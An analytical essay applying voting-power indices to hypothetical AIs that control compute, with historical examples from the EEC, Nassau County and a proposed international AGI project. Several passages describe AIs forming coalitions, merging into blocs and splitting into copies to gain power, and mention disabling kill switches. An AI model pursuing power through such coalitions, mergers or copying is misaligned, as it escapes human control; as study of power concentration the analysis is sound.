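- Take any two games with the same players. A player's scores in them have the same total as its scores in two further games: one in which a coalition must win both of the original games, and one in which it has to win only one.

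The Penrose–Banzhaf index satisfies all of these axioms except the third. Its scores add up instead to the total number of pivotal positions divided by 2^(n − 1). So anyone who accepts the other axioms still has to decide whether power is a fixed quantity to be shared out. Felsenthal and Machover also find the last axiom far from compelling. Shapley and Shubik were wrong to claim that any other way of assigning power leads to logical inconsistency.

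The two minor indices fit fewer cases. The Deegan–Packel index assumes that the members of a winning coalition divide a prize equally, which is hard to believe when OpenAI could replace one of its small partners with another but they could replace OpenAI only with Google DeepMind. Holler's index would suit a coalition that wins something all its members can use without depleting it, such as a scientific discovery. Felsenthal and Machover object that such a coalition has no good reason to stay minimal. The usual reason for expelling an unnecessary member is that it takes a share from the others, which doesn't happen with a discovery.

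### Independent or similar voters

The Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence, under a different assumption about how the players vote. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) sets out a result that the mathematician Philip Straffin proved in 1977. A player's chance of being decisive equals its Penrose–Banzhaf score if each player's probability of voting yes is drawn independently at random, and its Shapley–Shubik score if a single random draw sets the same probability for all of them. With a shared probability, the players tend to favor the same proposals.

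On a divisive proposal, which each AI has a 50 percent chance of supporting, OpenAI is decisive 50 percent of the time and SpaceXAI 25 percent. On a popular one, where that chance is 90 percent, the figures fall to 12.2 and 3.2 percent, a proportionally larger drop for SpaceXAI. Averaging each AI's figure over all probabilities of support from 0 to 100 percent gives its Shapley–Shubik score, which is 30 percent for OpenAI and 13.3 percent for SpaceXAI.

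This makes only a modest difference with five players, but it can make a very big difference when there is one large player and many tiny ones. Suppose one AI has 400 votes, 600 others have one vote each, and a majority is 501. The large AI is decisive if between 101 and 500 of the small ones vote yes. If each small AI decides its vote by tossing a fair coin, about 300 will vote yes, and almost never fewer than 250 or more than 350. The Penrose–Banzhaf index therefore gives the large AI practically all the power. If the small AIs instead all vote yes with the same probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, every number of yes votes from 0 to 600 is equally likely. The large AI is then decisive in 400 cases out of 601, which gives it a Shapley–Shubik score of 66.6 percent.

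*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* uses the Penrose–Banzhaf index for the International Monetary Fund. It relies on work by Dennis Leech, who found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's influence in bodies with a few large members and many small ones. In Leech's study of large companies, the biggest shareholders' Penrose–Banzhaf scores agreed much better with expert opinion than their Shapley–Shubik scores did.

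This might not hold for AIs. Thousands of small shareholders have little contact with each other and own their shares for different reasons. Many small AIs might be trained on much the same data, so they could easily agree for the same reasons, which would favour the Shapley–Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover object that Straffin's second assumption in effect treats voters as identical clones, and that an index based on it no longer measures the rule alone. For AI systems, though, the assumption might be quite realistic.

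### Computing the scores

The five developers can form only 32 coalitions, so it is easy to check every one. Napel describes a way to program this in which the binary form of each number from 0 to 31 stands for one coalition, with a 1 for each member. For example, 21 is 10101 in binary, so it stands for the coalition of players 1, 3 and 5. But each additional player doubles the number of coalitions, so thirty players can form about a billion, and sixty about a billion billion.

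There is a much faster method if many coalitions have the same total weight. To find OpenAI's score in [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1], write a factor (1 + x^w) for every other player, where w is its weight, and multiply:

(1 + x²)(1 + x)(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 3x + 4x² + 4x³ + 3x⁴ + x⁵

This is a *generating function*. Its exponents are total weights, and the coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that weight. For example, the term 4x³ means that four coalitions of the other developers have weight 3. OpenAI has weight 2 and the quota is 4, so it is pivotal for the 4 + 4 = 8 coalitions of weight 2 or 3, as before. For the Shapley–Shubik index, a second variable tracks the number of members in each coalition.

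A computer usually does the multiplication by *dynamic programming*. It keeps a table of how many coalitions have each total weight and updates it for one player at a time. If there are 10 coalitions of weight 50, adding a player of weight 7 to each gives 10 more coalitions of weight 57. For n players and a quota of q, the best earlier algorithms found every player's Penrose–Banzhaf score in a number of steps roughly proportional to n × q. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced this to n + q log q by using a fast method for multiplying long polynomials. For Shapley–Shubik scores, they reduced it from n² × q to n × q log q. With a thousand players and a quota of a million, the Penrose–Banzhaf improvement cuts the number of steps by a factor of about fifty, ignoring constant factors.

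The amount of computation all of these methods need depends on the size of the quota. Counting the five developers' compute in single H100e instead of thousands makes the table a thousand times longer without changing the scores. Rounding shortens the table, and the scores stay the same as long as it doesn't change which coalitions win.

For larger games, analysts can estimate a player's score by sampling coalitions at random and recording how often the player is pivotal. With 10,000 coalitions, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is half a percentage point, regardless of the number of players. Shapley and the mathematician Irwin Mann used sampling to study the American Electoral College, and later switched to generating functions to get exact results.

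No known algorithm is fast for every game, and there probably isn't one. Computing either of the two main indices is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Kakimura and Terai cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can always get within a constant factor of the Shapley–Shubik score unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is consistent with the success of sampling, which can show that a player's score is below one percent but may be unable to distinguish one in a billion from zero.

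Deciding whether someone could weaken a player by removing others is harder still. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* proves this for the Penrose–Banzhaf index. The problem involves searching through possible sets of players to remove and doing a hard count for each. The answer isn't obvious even in a small game. In [8; 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3], removing a player with weight 3 lowers the score of a player with weight 2 from 1/4 to 3/16, but removing another player with weight 2 has no effect on it.

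In the five-developer example, removing any one developer while keeping the quota at 3,064 leaves the Penrose–Banzhaf scores of the other four unchanged. For example, OpenAI is pivotal for as many coalitions with SpaceXAI as without it, so removing SpaceXAI halves both the number of coalitions for which OpenAI is pivotal and the total number of coalitions.

Equal votes make the problem much easier, because then only the number of voters on each side matters. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) uses this fact to score AI models that vote on a label, such as classifiers labelling an image. The most common label wins, and ties are broken at random. When there are two possible labels, the paper's formulas give each model's exact score in time proportional to the number of models. If three of five models are right about an image, for example,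 each of those three has a Banzhaf score of 11/32 and each of the other two has −9/32. The method doesn't cover weighted votes, so it can't handle AIs with unequal resources.

### Do the indices leave out too much?

In 1999 the political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis urged their colleagues to stop applying power indices to the European Union. They objected mainly that the indices don't account for what the voters want. Two governments with the same weight get the same score, even if one always votes with its neighbours and the other agrees with nobody.

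Information about the developers' preferences can change their ranking. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind would never join the same coalition. Six minimal winning coalitions remain, each with one large developer and two small ones. Each small developer now belongs to four of the six and each large one to only three, so by this count SpaceXAI ranks ahead of OpenAI.

Several researchers replied to Garrett and Tsebelis, including Holler and Widgrén, and Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*. The indices measure *a priori* power, the part that comes from the voting rule alone. According to Felsenthal and Machover's later account, everyone who replied agreed that the indices don't measure the actual power of known voters on known issues. People who design a constitution need to know how much power the rule itself gives each member, just as they may want equality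 before the law without expecting everyone to do equally well in court.

This is a good answer for the European Union, where governments negotiated the weights. It is less useful here, since nobody designed the distribution of compute as a constitution. Felsenthal and Machover also argue that, over the long term, nobody knows which issues will come up or who will agree with whom, so treating all divisions as equally likely is the best available estimate. This argument fits AI better, because we know much less about what the AIs of 2030 will want than about what France wants.

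Garrett and Tsebelis also objected that the indices leave out procedure, such as the European Commission's right to decide what the governments vote on. Felsenthal and Machover replied that one can combine several voting bodies into a single, more complicated rule and analyse that rule.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) suggests that a rule can't be scored without assumptions about the voters. It looks at a voter's *menu*, the set of outcomes the voter can bring about given what everyone else does. The menu contains two outcomes if the voter is decisive and one otherwise. The classic a priori indices ignore any particular voter's preferences, but they are averages of the menu's size, and taking an average requires an assumption about how the others' preferences are distributed. If the others' votes are decided by fair coin flips, OpenAI has 1.5 outcomes to choose from on average and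 SpaceXAI has 1.25. A different assumption gives different numbers.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that guess on elections. If voters toss coins, larger electorates should produce much closer results because the random differences average out. The typical percentage margin should be proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent across the states was −0.16. For the US House and Senate, state legislatures and European national elections, it was also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

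Gelman and colleagues blame local, regional and national swings, which move many voters in the same direction. To check this, they removed the national swings from the presidential data and reassigned congressional districts to states at random. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if voters tossed coins.

The finding undermines one well-known use of the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Penrose recommended giving countries power in a world assembly in proportion to the square root of their populations, arguing that each citizen of a large country would otherwise have too much influence. Gelman and colleagues argue that, with real elections, votes in proportion to population are basically fair. The problem remains even if an index is meant only for designing rules, because the design depends on how often elections are close.

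Their results are less informative about a game with five players, because they tested how thousands or millions of people vote within a state or country and set aside the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of something else. But the coin-tossing model failed because voters who respond to the same events don't vote independently, and the same may be true of AIs. Penrose admitted that his assumption "does not correspond closely with the facts as usually understood", but he thought it was still useful because representatives' future decisions are so hard to predict.

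*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports some contrary evidence from an experiment in which people with unequal blocks of votes traded support in supervised chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and the participants' vote shares did not. But the experimenters chose the participants and the setting to reduce every political force other than vote trading. The experiment is a fair test of whether the indices measure the power that votes alone provide, which isn't quite what Garrett and Tsebelis questioned.

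Someone who knows which players tend to act together can include that in the calculation. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using power indices to explain the outputs of AI systems, describes the Owen value, which applies the Shapley–Shubik idea first to groups of such players and then to the members of each group. Felsenthal and Machover favour such extensions if they give the ordinary a priori scores when there is no information about the voters. They also warn that real voters' preferences and relationships can rarely be measured accurately enough to get reliable figures.

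## Why power differs from resource share

Under majority rule, Anthropic has no more power than SpaceXAI despite its much larger share of the compute. Gaps like this have several causes, most of which have occurred in real voting bodies.

### Votes that complete nothing

A player's weight matters only if it turns some losing coalition into a winning one. In 1958 the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, used the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], which required 12 of 17 votes to pass a proposal. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Every other country had an even number of votes, so a losing coalition without Luxembourg had at most 10. Adding Luxembourg brought the total to at most 11, which still lost. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy, a player whose vote never changes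 the outcome, despite having 5.9 percent of the votes.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this common textbook example describes only part of the treaty. The rule in the example applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted votes required 12 votes and the support of four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy together had 12 votes but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Every state also had a veto until the end of 1965, and a compromise in 1966 gave each an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake. Luxembourg's vote was therefore useless for a shorter time and on fewer questions than the textbooks suggest.

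The other standard example is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, in 1964. The town of Hempstead had two supervisors with 31 votes each. Oyster Bay had 28 votes, North Hempstead 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. If 58 of the 115 votes are enough to win, any two of the three largest players can win together. The three smallest have only 25 votes combined, which can't bring any one large player to 58, so all three are dummies and North Hempstead has no more power with 21 votes than Glen Cove has with 2.

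In *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals put the share of Hempstead's two supervisors at 49.6 percent, not the majority that 62 of 115 votes would have given them. The county charter barred any town from casting more than half of the votes. Since 62 is 49.6 percent of 125, the board may have counted ten votes that nobody could cast, which would make the quota 63. Hempstead's supervisors would then be one vote short, and any other supervisor could complete their coalition. The supervisors known as dummies may therefore have had some power. Glen Cove would be pivotal for 3 of the 32 coalitions the other supervisors can form, and North Hempstead for 7.

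### Gaining power when others join

Luxembourg gained power when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the EEC in 1973, according to figures from Felsenthal and Machover. One might have expected the new members to dilute the power of the old ones.

| Year | Luxembourg's votes | Quota | Luxembourg's share of votes | Penrose–Banzhaf score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | 1 of 17 | 12 | 5.9% | 0% |
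| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 41 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 45 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 1986 | 2 of 76 | 54 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 1995 | 2 of 87 | 62 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

In 1973 the four largest states together had 40 votes, one short of the quota, so Luxembourg could complete their coalition. Any three of them also had 40 votes with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg could therefore turn five of the 256 possible coalitions of the other states from losing to winning. In 1981, after Greece joined, Luxembourg's score equalled those of Denmark and Ireland, which had three votes each. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. No other state gained power from an enlargement in this period.

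The same thing can happen with AI developers. Suppose a sixth developer with 300,000 H100e joins the five-developer example, and a coalition still needs more than half of the total compute, which now means at least 3,214 thousand H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic can win with the newcomer's help because the three have 3,233 thousand. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have 3,194 thousand and can no longer win. Anthropic's share of the compute falls from 19.4 to 18.5 percent, but its Penrose–Banzhaf score rises from 25 to 31.3 percent. Meta's and SpaceXAI's scores fall from 25 to 18.8 percent. A developer in Anthropic's position could therefore have good reason to welcome a small competitor, while a developer in Meta's position could have good reason to oppose it.

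### The quota

Suppose a coalition of the original five developers needs two-thirds of their compute, or 4,085. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now need Anthropic or Meta as well; SpaceXAI isn't large enough to complete their coalition. Any four developers also win. The Shapley–Shubik count over the 120 possible orders of joining is as follows:

- OpenAI is pivotal in 8 orders where it joins third, after Google DeepMind and either Anthropic or Meta. It is pivotal in 24 where it joins fourth. That makes 32, or 26.7 percent, and Google DeepMind has the same score.
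- Anthropic is pivotal in 4 orders where it joins third, after the two large developers, and in 18 where it joins fourth. That makes 22, or 18.3 percent, and Meta has the same score.
- SpaceXAI is pivotal only when it joins fourth, after Anthropic, Meta and one large developer. That happens in 12 orders, or 10 percent.

These scores are close to the compute shares of 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 percent. This game's smallest whole-number weights, [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 1], preserve much more of the differences in compute than the majority game's [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1].

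It would be a mistake to conclude that a higher quota makes power more proportional in general. Here are the Shapley–Shubik scores for other quotas:

| Quota, as a share of the five's compute | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each | Anthropic and Meta, each | SpaceXAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 50% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 60% | 28.3% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Two-thirds | 26.7% | 18.3% | 10.0% |
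| 75% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 85% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 95% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

SpaceXAI's power falls, rises, stays level, drops to zero and then reaches one-fifth, even though its chips stay the same. The close match at two-thirds is partly luck.

Despite these jumps, a player's average Shapley–Shubik score equals its share of the weight if the quota is drawn at random, with every value from zero to the total weight equally likely. *Voting Power and Proportional Representation* cites this result, which Shapley published in 1961. It holds because, when the players' weights are added up in any order, OpenAI's weight covers 28.4 percent of the distance from zero to the total. A random quota falls within that stretch 28.4 percent of the time, and OpenAI is then pivotal. The average is the same if the quota is drawn only from the upper half of the range, because any part of OpenAI's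 stretch that lies in the lower half in one order lies in the upper half when that order is reversed.

The best argument for using resource shares as a measure of power is probably that nobody knows the quota in a contest of strength. Someone who considers every quota above half equally likely should expect power to match compute on average. But the argument only works for someone who knows nothing more about the quota. An AI that knows the quota is 85 percent has no reason to offer SpaceXAI anything.

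Nassau County shows how changing the quota affects power when the votes stay the same. The plan it adopted in 1972 gave Hempstead's two supervisors 35 votes each, Oyster Bay 32, North Hempstead 23, Long Beach 3 and Glen Cove 2. An ordinary decision needed 71 of the 130 votes, and one that required "two-thirds" needed 92. The 1993 decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* lists the power percentages from the county's computer analysis, which are normalised Penrose–Banzhaf scores.

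| Municipality | Share of votes | Power with a quota of 71 | Power with a quota of 92 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hempstead (both supervisors) | 53.8% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Oyster Bay | 24.6% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| North Hempstead | 17.7% | 13.0% | 20.8% |
| Long Beach | 2.3% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Glen Cove | 1.5% | 5.6% | 4.2% |

The court gives 54.6 percent for Hempstead at the lower quota, but a recount gives 55.6, and the court's column doesn't add up to 100. North Hempstead's relative power rises by more than half under the higher quota and equals Oyster Bay's, because Hempstead, with 70 votes, now needs the support of one or the other.

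Residents who challenged the 1972 plan called it a "warmed over version" of the one the courts had already rejected. If the old quota was 63, they were right, because the two plans have the same winning coalitions despite their different weights.

### The voting rule of an "Intelsat for AGI"

States choose the quota when they write a treaty, and one recent proposal for AI is detailed enough to analyse. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an organisation in which a coalition of countries would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The organisation is modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, and would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia,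 New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

Only countries can vote, and their votes are allocated according to equity. The US has 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders have 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries in good standing, including non-members that refrain from training frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

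Most decisions take a simple majority, so the US decides them alone and every other country is a dummy. Forethought openly accepts this to get the US to join and to keep decisions quick. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US can veto these because everyone else together has at most 48 percent of the votes, but to pass one it needs at least five of the other eight founders, so any four of them can block it.

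The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If countries buy the whole 23 percent, the US needs another 14.7 points to reach two-thirds, and a single large buyer could supply them. If China held 15 points, for example, it and the US could amend the treaty even if all the other founders objected.

Equity without votes causes another problem, because the proposal doesn't specify whether the two-thirds quota applies to all equity or only to votes that someone can cast. Suppose companies buy the whole 23 percent, and the countries in good standing can vote their 10 percent. If only votes that can be cast count, the US has 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, and meets the quota alone. This happens once companies and individuals hold 22 points. If all equity counts, the companies' shares work like Nassau County's missing votes.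 The US and the other founders then have 67 percent, just enough to meet the quota, while the US and the countries in good standing have 62 percent and fall short.

The founders' agreement is therefore the real check on the US. When the US can meet the vote condition alone, a major decision passes under the fuller rule if the US and any five other founders support it. The US is pivotal if it joins sixth or later among the nine founders, which gives it a Shapley–Shubik score of 44.4 percent. The other founders score 6.9 percent each, more than three times their average equity of 1.9 percent. Countries outside the founding group score zero, however much they invest.

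The votes are also only part of these countries' bargaining power. Forethought suggests giving leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, and splitting the encrypted model between the founders so that nobody can unlock it unless two-thirds of them agree. If each founder can use its switch alone, even New Zealand could stop a project that the US controls by vote. New Zealand couldn't make the project do anything, and the US might try to disable the switches. But if a partner might seize the whole project, these measures seem likely to matter more than a few points of equity.

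### Players that can't work together

The indices treat every coalition as possible. A *compatibility graph* drops this assumption. It has a dot for each player and a line between any two that can work together. In a strict version, a coalition can form only if every pair of its members has a line between them. In a looser version, the lines only need to link all the members into one connected group, so two players that won't deal with each other directly can use a third member as a go-between.

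Suppose, purely as an illustration, that SpaceXAI can work only with Anthropic, while the other four developers can all work with each other. These are the Penrose–Banzhaf scores under majority rule:

| Developer | All can work together | SpaceXAI needs Anthropic as a go-between | Every pair must be compatible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
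| Meta | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

With a go-between, SpaceXAI can still help OpenAI and Anthropic win, but not OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic gains because a coalition of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI has enough compute but now can't work without Anthropic. Meta loses half its power, even though its own relationships haven't changed, because it often relied on SpaceXAI to complete a majority. In the strict version, SpaceXAI is a dummy because it could win only with a large developer, and neither will work with it.

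Which version is better depends on what the coalition has to do. Two AIs might divide territory through an intermediary they both trust, but they would probably need to deal with each other directly to train a model together.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* uses a graph to score the talks that come before a vote. It assumes that every pair of states can talk and that their conversations happen in a random order. The conversation that completes a winning coalition is pivotal, and the two states in it share the credit. For example, if France has agreed with Germany and Belgium, and Belgium with Luxembourg, the four have 11 votes. If Luxembourg then brings in the Netherlands, the coalition has a majority, and those two states share the credit. Luxembourg scores 10.0 percent, even under the rule that makes its vote useless.

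That seems generous. Belgium could have contacted the Netherlands directly, and the measure gives some credit to every player in a fully connected group unless one player can win alone. Crediting go-betweens does make sense where they are scarce or especially trusted. During a French boycott of the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the six governments talking, and the compromise of January 1966 came out of meetings he chaired. An AI with little compute could be valuable for the same reason if other AIs believed what it told them.

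### Errors in the estimates

The weights in a parliament are exact, but those of the five developers are estimates. If the other four medians are right and Anthropic's true figure lies somewhere in Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, the Shapley–Shubik scores under majority rule are as follows:

| Anthropic's compute, thousand H100e | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta and SpaceXAI, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
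| 842 to 1,450 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 1,452 to 1,714 | 40.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| 1,716 to 1,717 | 30.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% | 13.3% |

Anthropic could have 29 percent less compute than the median estimate, or 22 percent more, without any change in the scores. Above that range, Anthropic and OpenAI can win as a pair, and Anthropic's score no longer equals those of Meta and SpaceXAI. At the median estimate, the pair is 131,000 H100e short of the quota, but Anthropic needs about 262,000 more to close the gap because its additional compute also raises the total and therefore the quota. At the top of the interval, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fall just short of the quota as a pair, and Google DeepMind takes Anthropic's former place among the small developers. Google DeepMind's power drops by more than half, although its compute is the same.

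An error in Google DeepMind's compute figure could have similar effects and may be more likely, since its share of Google's running compute is a guess. If that share is a third instead of 46 percent, Google DeepMind has about 1,147,000 H100e. OpenAI can then win with either Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which gives the scores in the middle row of the table.

A difference of one vote can also change a member's power substantially. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* (1984), lists the weights that the county adopted after the 1980 census, [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Long Beach, with 7 votes, had 5.8 percent of the power, and Glen Cove, with 6, had 1.9 percent. Hempstead's two supervisors had 58 votes together, so Long Beach's votes could bring them to the 65 needed to pass a measure, while Glen Cove's left them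 one short. The county intended roughly this result, because its law required each municipality's power to match its population, and it used a computer analysis to help choose the weights.

Estimates of five AI developers' compute are unlikely to be accurate to within one percent, so a single set of power scores based on them is misleading. Calculating scores for many possible sets of weights and reporting how often each result occurs is better. The coalitions closest to the quota, such as OpenAI and Anthropic here, matter most because a small error in the weights can change whether they meet it.

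### When power does follow weight

With many small players, most of these problems fade. In 1952 Penrose gave an approximation for a player's score under majority rule when there are many players and each has only a small part of the total weight:

Penrose–Banzhaf score of i ≈ (weight of i) × √(2 / (π × the sum of all players' squared weights))

The square root is the same for everyone, so a player with twice the weight has about twice the power. Lindner and Machover (2003) make this precise in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*. Under suitable conditions, the *Penrose limit theorem* holds that the ratio of any two players' power approaches the ratio of their weights as more players are added, if existing players keep their weights and the quota stays a fixed share of the total.

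Penrose never gave a rigorous proof, and the conditions are necessary. Under majority rule with one player of weight 1 and three of weight 2, any two of the larger players win with 4 of the 7 votes. The small player is a dummy, so it has no power. If a fourth player with weight 2 joins, a majority takes 5 of the 9 votes. Any three players then win and no two do, so the small player has the same power as each of the others. As more players with weight 2 join, its power keeps switching between zero and equal to theirs, so it never settles at half of theirs.

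Lindner and Machover prove the theorem in two cases. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it holds at any fixed percentage quota if each player's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero as more players join, but all the players with that player's weight together keep a significant share. For the Penrose–Banzhaf index, it holds at a quota of one half if the weights are whole numbers with only finitely many values, and the values that keep recurring have no common divisor greater than 1. The example fails this last condition because only the weight 2 keeps recurring. The theorem would hold if players with weight 1 also kept joining.

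*Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold* (Lindner and Owen, 2007) gives counterexamples showing that, at other quotas, the ratio of two players' Penrose–Banzhaf scores can fail to approach the ratio of their weights even as the number of players grows without limit. Lindner and Machover still expect the theorem to hold for almost all randomly chosen weights. Power can also be close to vote share in real bodies with a limited number of members. Under the Treaty of Nice rule for a European Union of 27 states, every state's normalised Penrose–Banzhaf score is within 10 percent of its share of the votes, and its Shapley–Shubik score is within 5 percent.

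Five developers are too few for Penrose's formula to be accurate. It gives OpenAI 48.2 percent, Google DeepMind 43.8, Anthropic 32.9, Meta 27.5 and SpaceXAI 17.0, while the true scores are 50 percent for the first two and 25 percent for the rest. The formula is roughly right about OpenAI but underestimates SpaceXAI by about a third. Adding more AIs would make it more accurate only if the largest AIs' shares also shrank. If OpenAI kept its 28.4 percent of the compute and countless tiny AIs held the rest, its Shapley–Shubik score under majority rule would be 28.4/71.6, or 39.7 percent. The same calculation gives an AI with 400 votes two-thirds of the power when 600 other AIs have one vote each.

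## Splitting into copies and merging into blocs

A player's power depends on its own resources and on how many other players share the rest. Splitting or merging can therefore change who has power without adding any chips. Political parties seldom do either overnight, but an AI could run as many copies of itself as its chips allow, and two AIs could hand everything they have to a common successor, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*.

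### Merging

Suppose Meta and SpaceXAI put a single AI in charge of all their compute, 1,611,000 H100e, and a coalition still needs a simple majority. Any two of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the new bloc can now form a majority without Anthropic, and none of the three can form one with Anthropic alone. Anthropic's Shapley–Shubik score therefore falls from 13.3 percent to zero, although it has as many chips as before. The bloc scores 33.3 percent, up from the 26.7 percent that Meta and SpaceXAI had between them.

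The same thing happens whichever two of the three smaller developers merge. In whole-number weights, the game changes from [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] to [4; 2, 2, 2, 1]. The quota and all the other weights are now even, so the player with weight 1 is a dummy, as Luxembourg was in 1958.

Here are the Shapley–Shubik scores for all the possible mergers of two developers, and for a merger of all three small ones:

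| Who merges | Combined score before | Bloc's score after | Everyone else after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two small developers | 26.7% | 33.3% | Large ones 33.3% each, third small one 0% |
| All three small developers | 40.0% | 33.3% | Large ones 33.3% each |
| One large and one small | 43.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% each |
| Both large developers | 60.0% | 100% | 0% |

Each of the three small developers has a reason to merge with one of the others before those two merge with each other. Once two have merged, admitting the third would leave the bloc's score at 33.3 percent and add another member to satisfy. A merger between OpenAI and SpaceXAI would hurt Google DeepMind most, reducing its score from 30 to 16.7 percent, the same as Anthropic's and Meta's.

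*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post, considers AIs that merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical descriptions of what they want. It argues that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so a safety method that removes this ability could make an AI less competitive. Anthropic's position in the table's first row illustrates how an AI that can't merge could lose all its power because two others did.

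By contrast, merging doesn't raise Meta and SpaceXAI's total influence on the Penrose–Banzhaf index before normalising. They score 25 percent each, and their bloc scores 50. A proof in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) implies that any two players' scores add up in this way when they merge, though the merger can still eliminate another player's influence. After normalising, the two companies' combined score does rise, from 28.6 to 33.3 percent, but only because Anthropic's loss reduces the total.

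### Splitting

Now suppose one of the players with weight 2 in [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] splits into two players with weight 1. The other large player is pivotal if it joins third or fourth out of six, so it scores 33.3 percent. The five players with weight 1 score 13.3 percent each. The two copies together have 26.7 percent, down from the original player's 30 percent, and the other large player gains the difference.

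With the actual compute figures, it is also true that none of the five companies can raise its score under majority rule by splitting its chips between two AIs. If OpenAI does this, the combined score falls from 30 percent to 26.7 percent, unless the smaller AI gets less than 263,000 H100e. In that case the smaller AI is a dummy and the combined score stays at 30 percent. The same is true of Google DeepMind. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI neither gain nor lose from any split in two.

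Aziz and colleagues call such a split *false-name manipulation*, because one player takes part under several names. Under other quotas, splitting can increase a player's power. In [6; 2, 2, 2], all three players have a veto and each scores a third. If one splits in two, the game becomes [6; 2, 2, 1, 1], where all four players have a veto and each scores a quarter. The player that split now has half of the total power, up from a third.

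With a quota of 5, the same split lowers the player's total score from a third to a sixth, because the two players with weight 2 then need only one of the copies. Splitting hurts when the copies can replace each other like this, and helps when the others need every copy.

The five developers would face the first situation if a coalition needed 95 percent of their combined compute. Each would have a veto and score 20 percent. SpaceXAI could split into two AIs with 307,500 H100e each, slightly more than the about 306,000 that a coalition could do without. Both AIs would then have a veto, and SpaceXAI's combined score would rise to 33.3 percent.

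The other developers could split their AIs too. If every developer ran as many equal AIs as it could while keeping a veto for each, there would be 18 AIs, with five each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three each for Anthropic and Meta, and two for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then have 27.8 percent of the power each, Anthropic and Meta 16.7 percent each, and SpaceXAI 11.1 percent. These scores are close to the developers' shares of the compute, so once everyone can split, giving every party an equal say has nearly the same result as dividing power by compute.

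SpaceXAI gains from splitting only if the others treat each copy as a separate party with its own claim. If they know that SpaceXAI controls both AIs, they can make it a single offer, as they would have before the split.

### How much a player can gain or lose

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can multiply a player's Shapley–Shubik score by at most 2n/(n + 1), where n is the number of players before the split. With five players the limit is 5/3, which SpaceXAI reaches in the example above. Splitting can also divide the score by as much as (n + 1)/2, so the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. A split in two can at most double a player's score on the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index.

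Splitting can lower a player's Shapley–Shubik score while raising its normalised Penrose–Banzhaf score. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the player with weight 2 scores 40 percent on the first index and 29.4 percent on the second. If it splits into two players with weight 1, all six players are equal, so the two copies together have a third of the power by either index.

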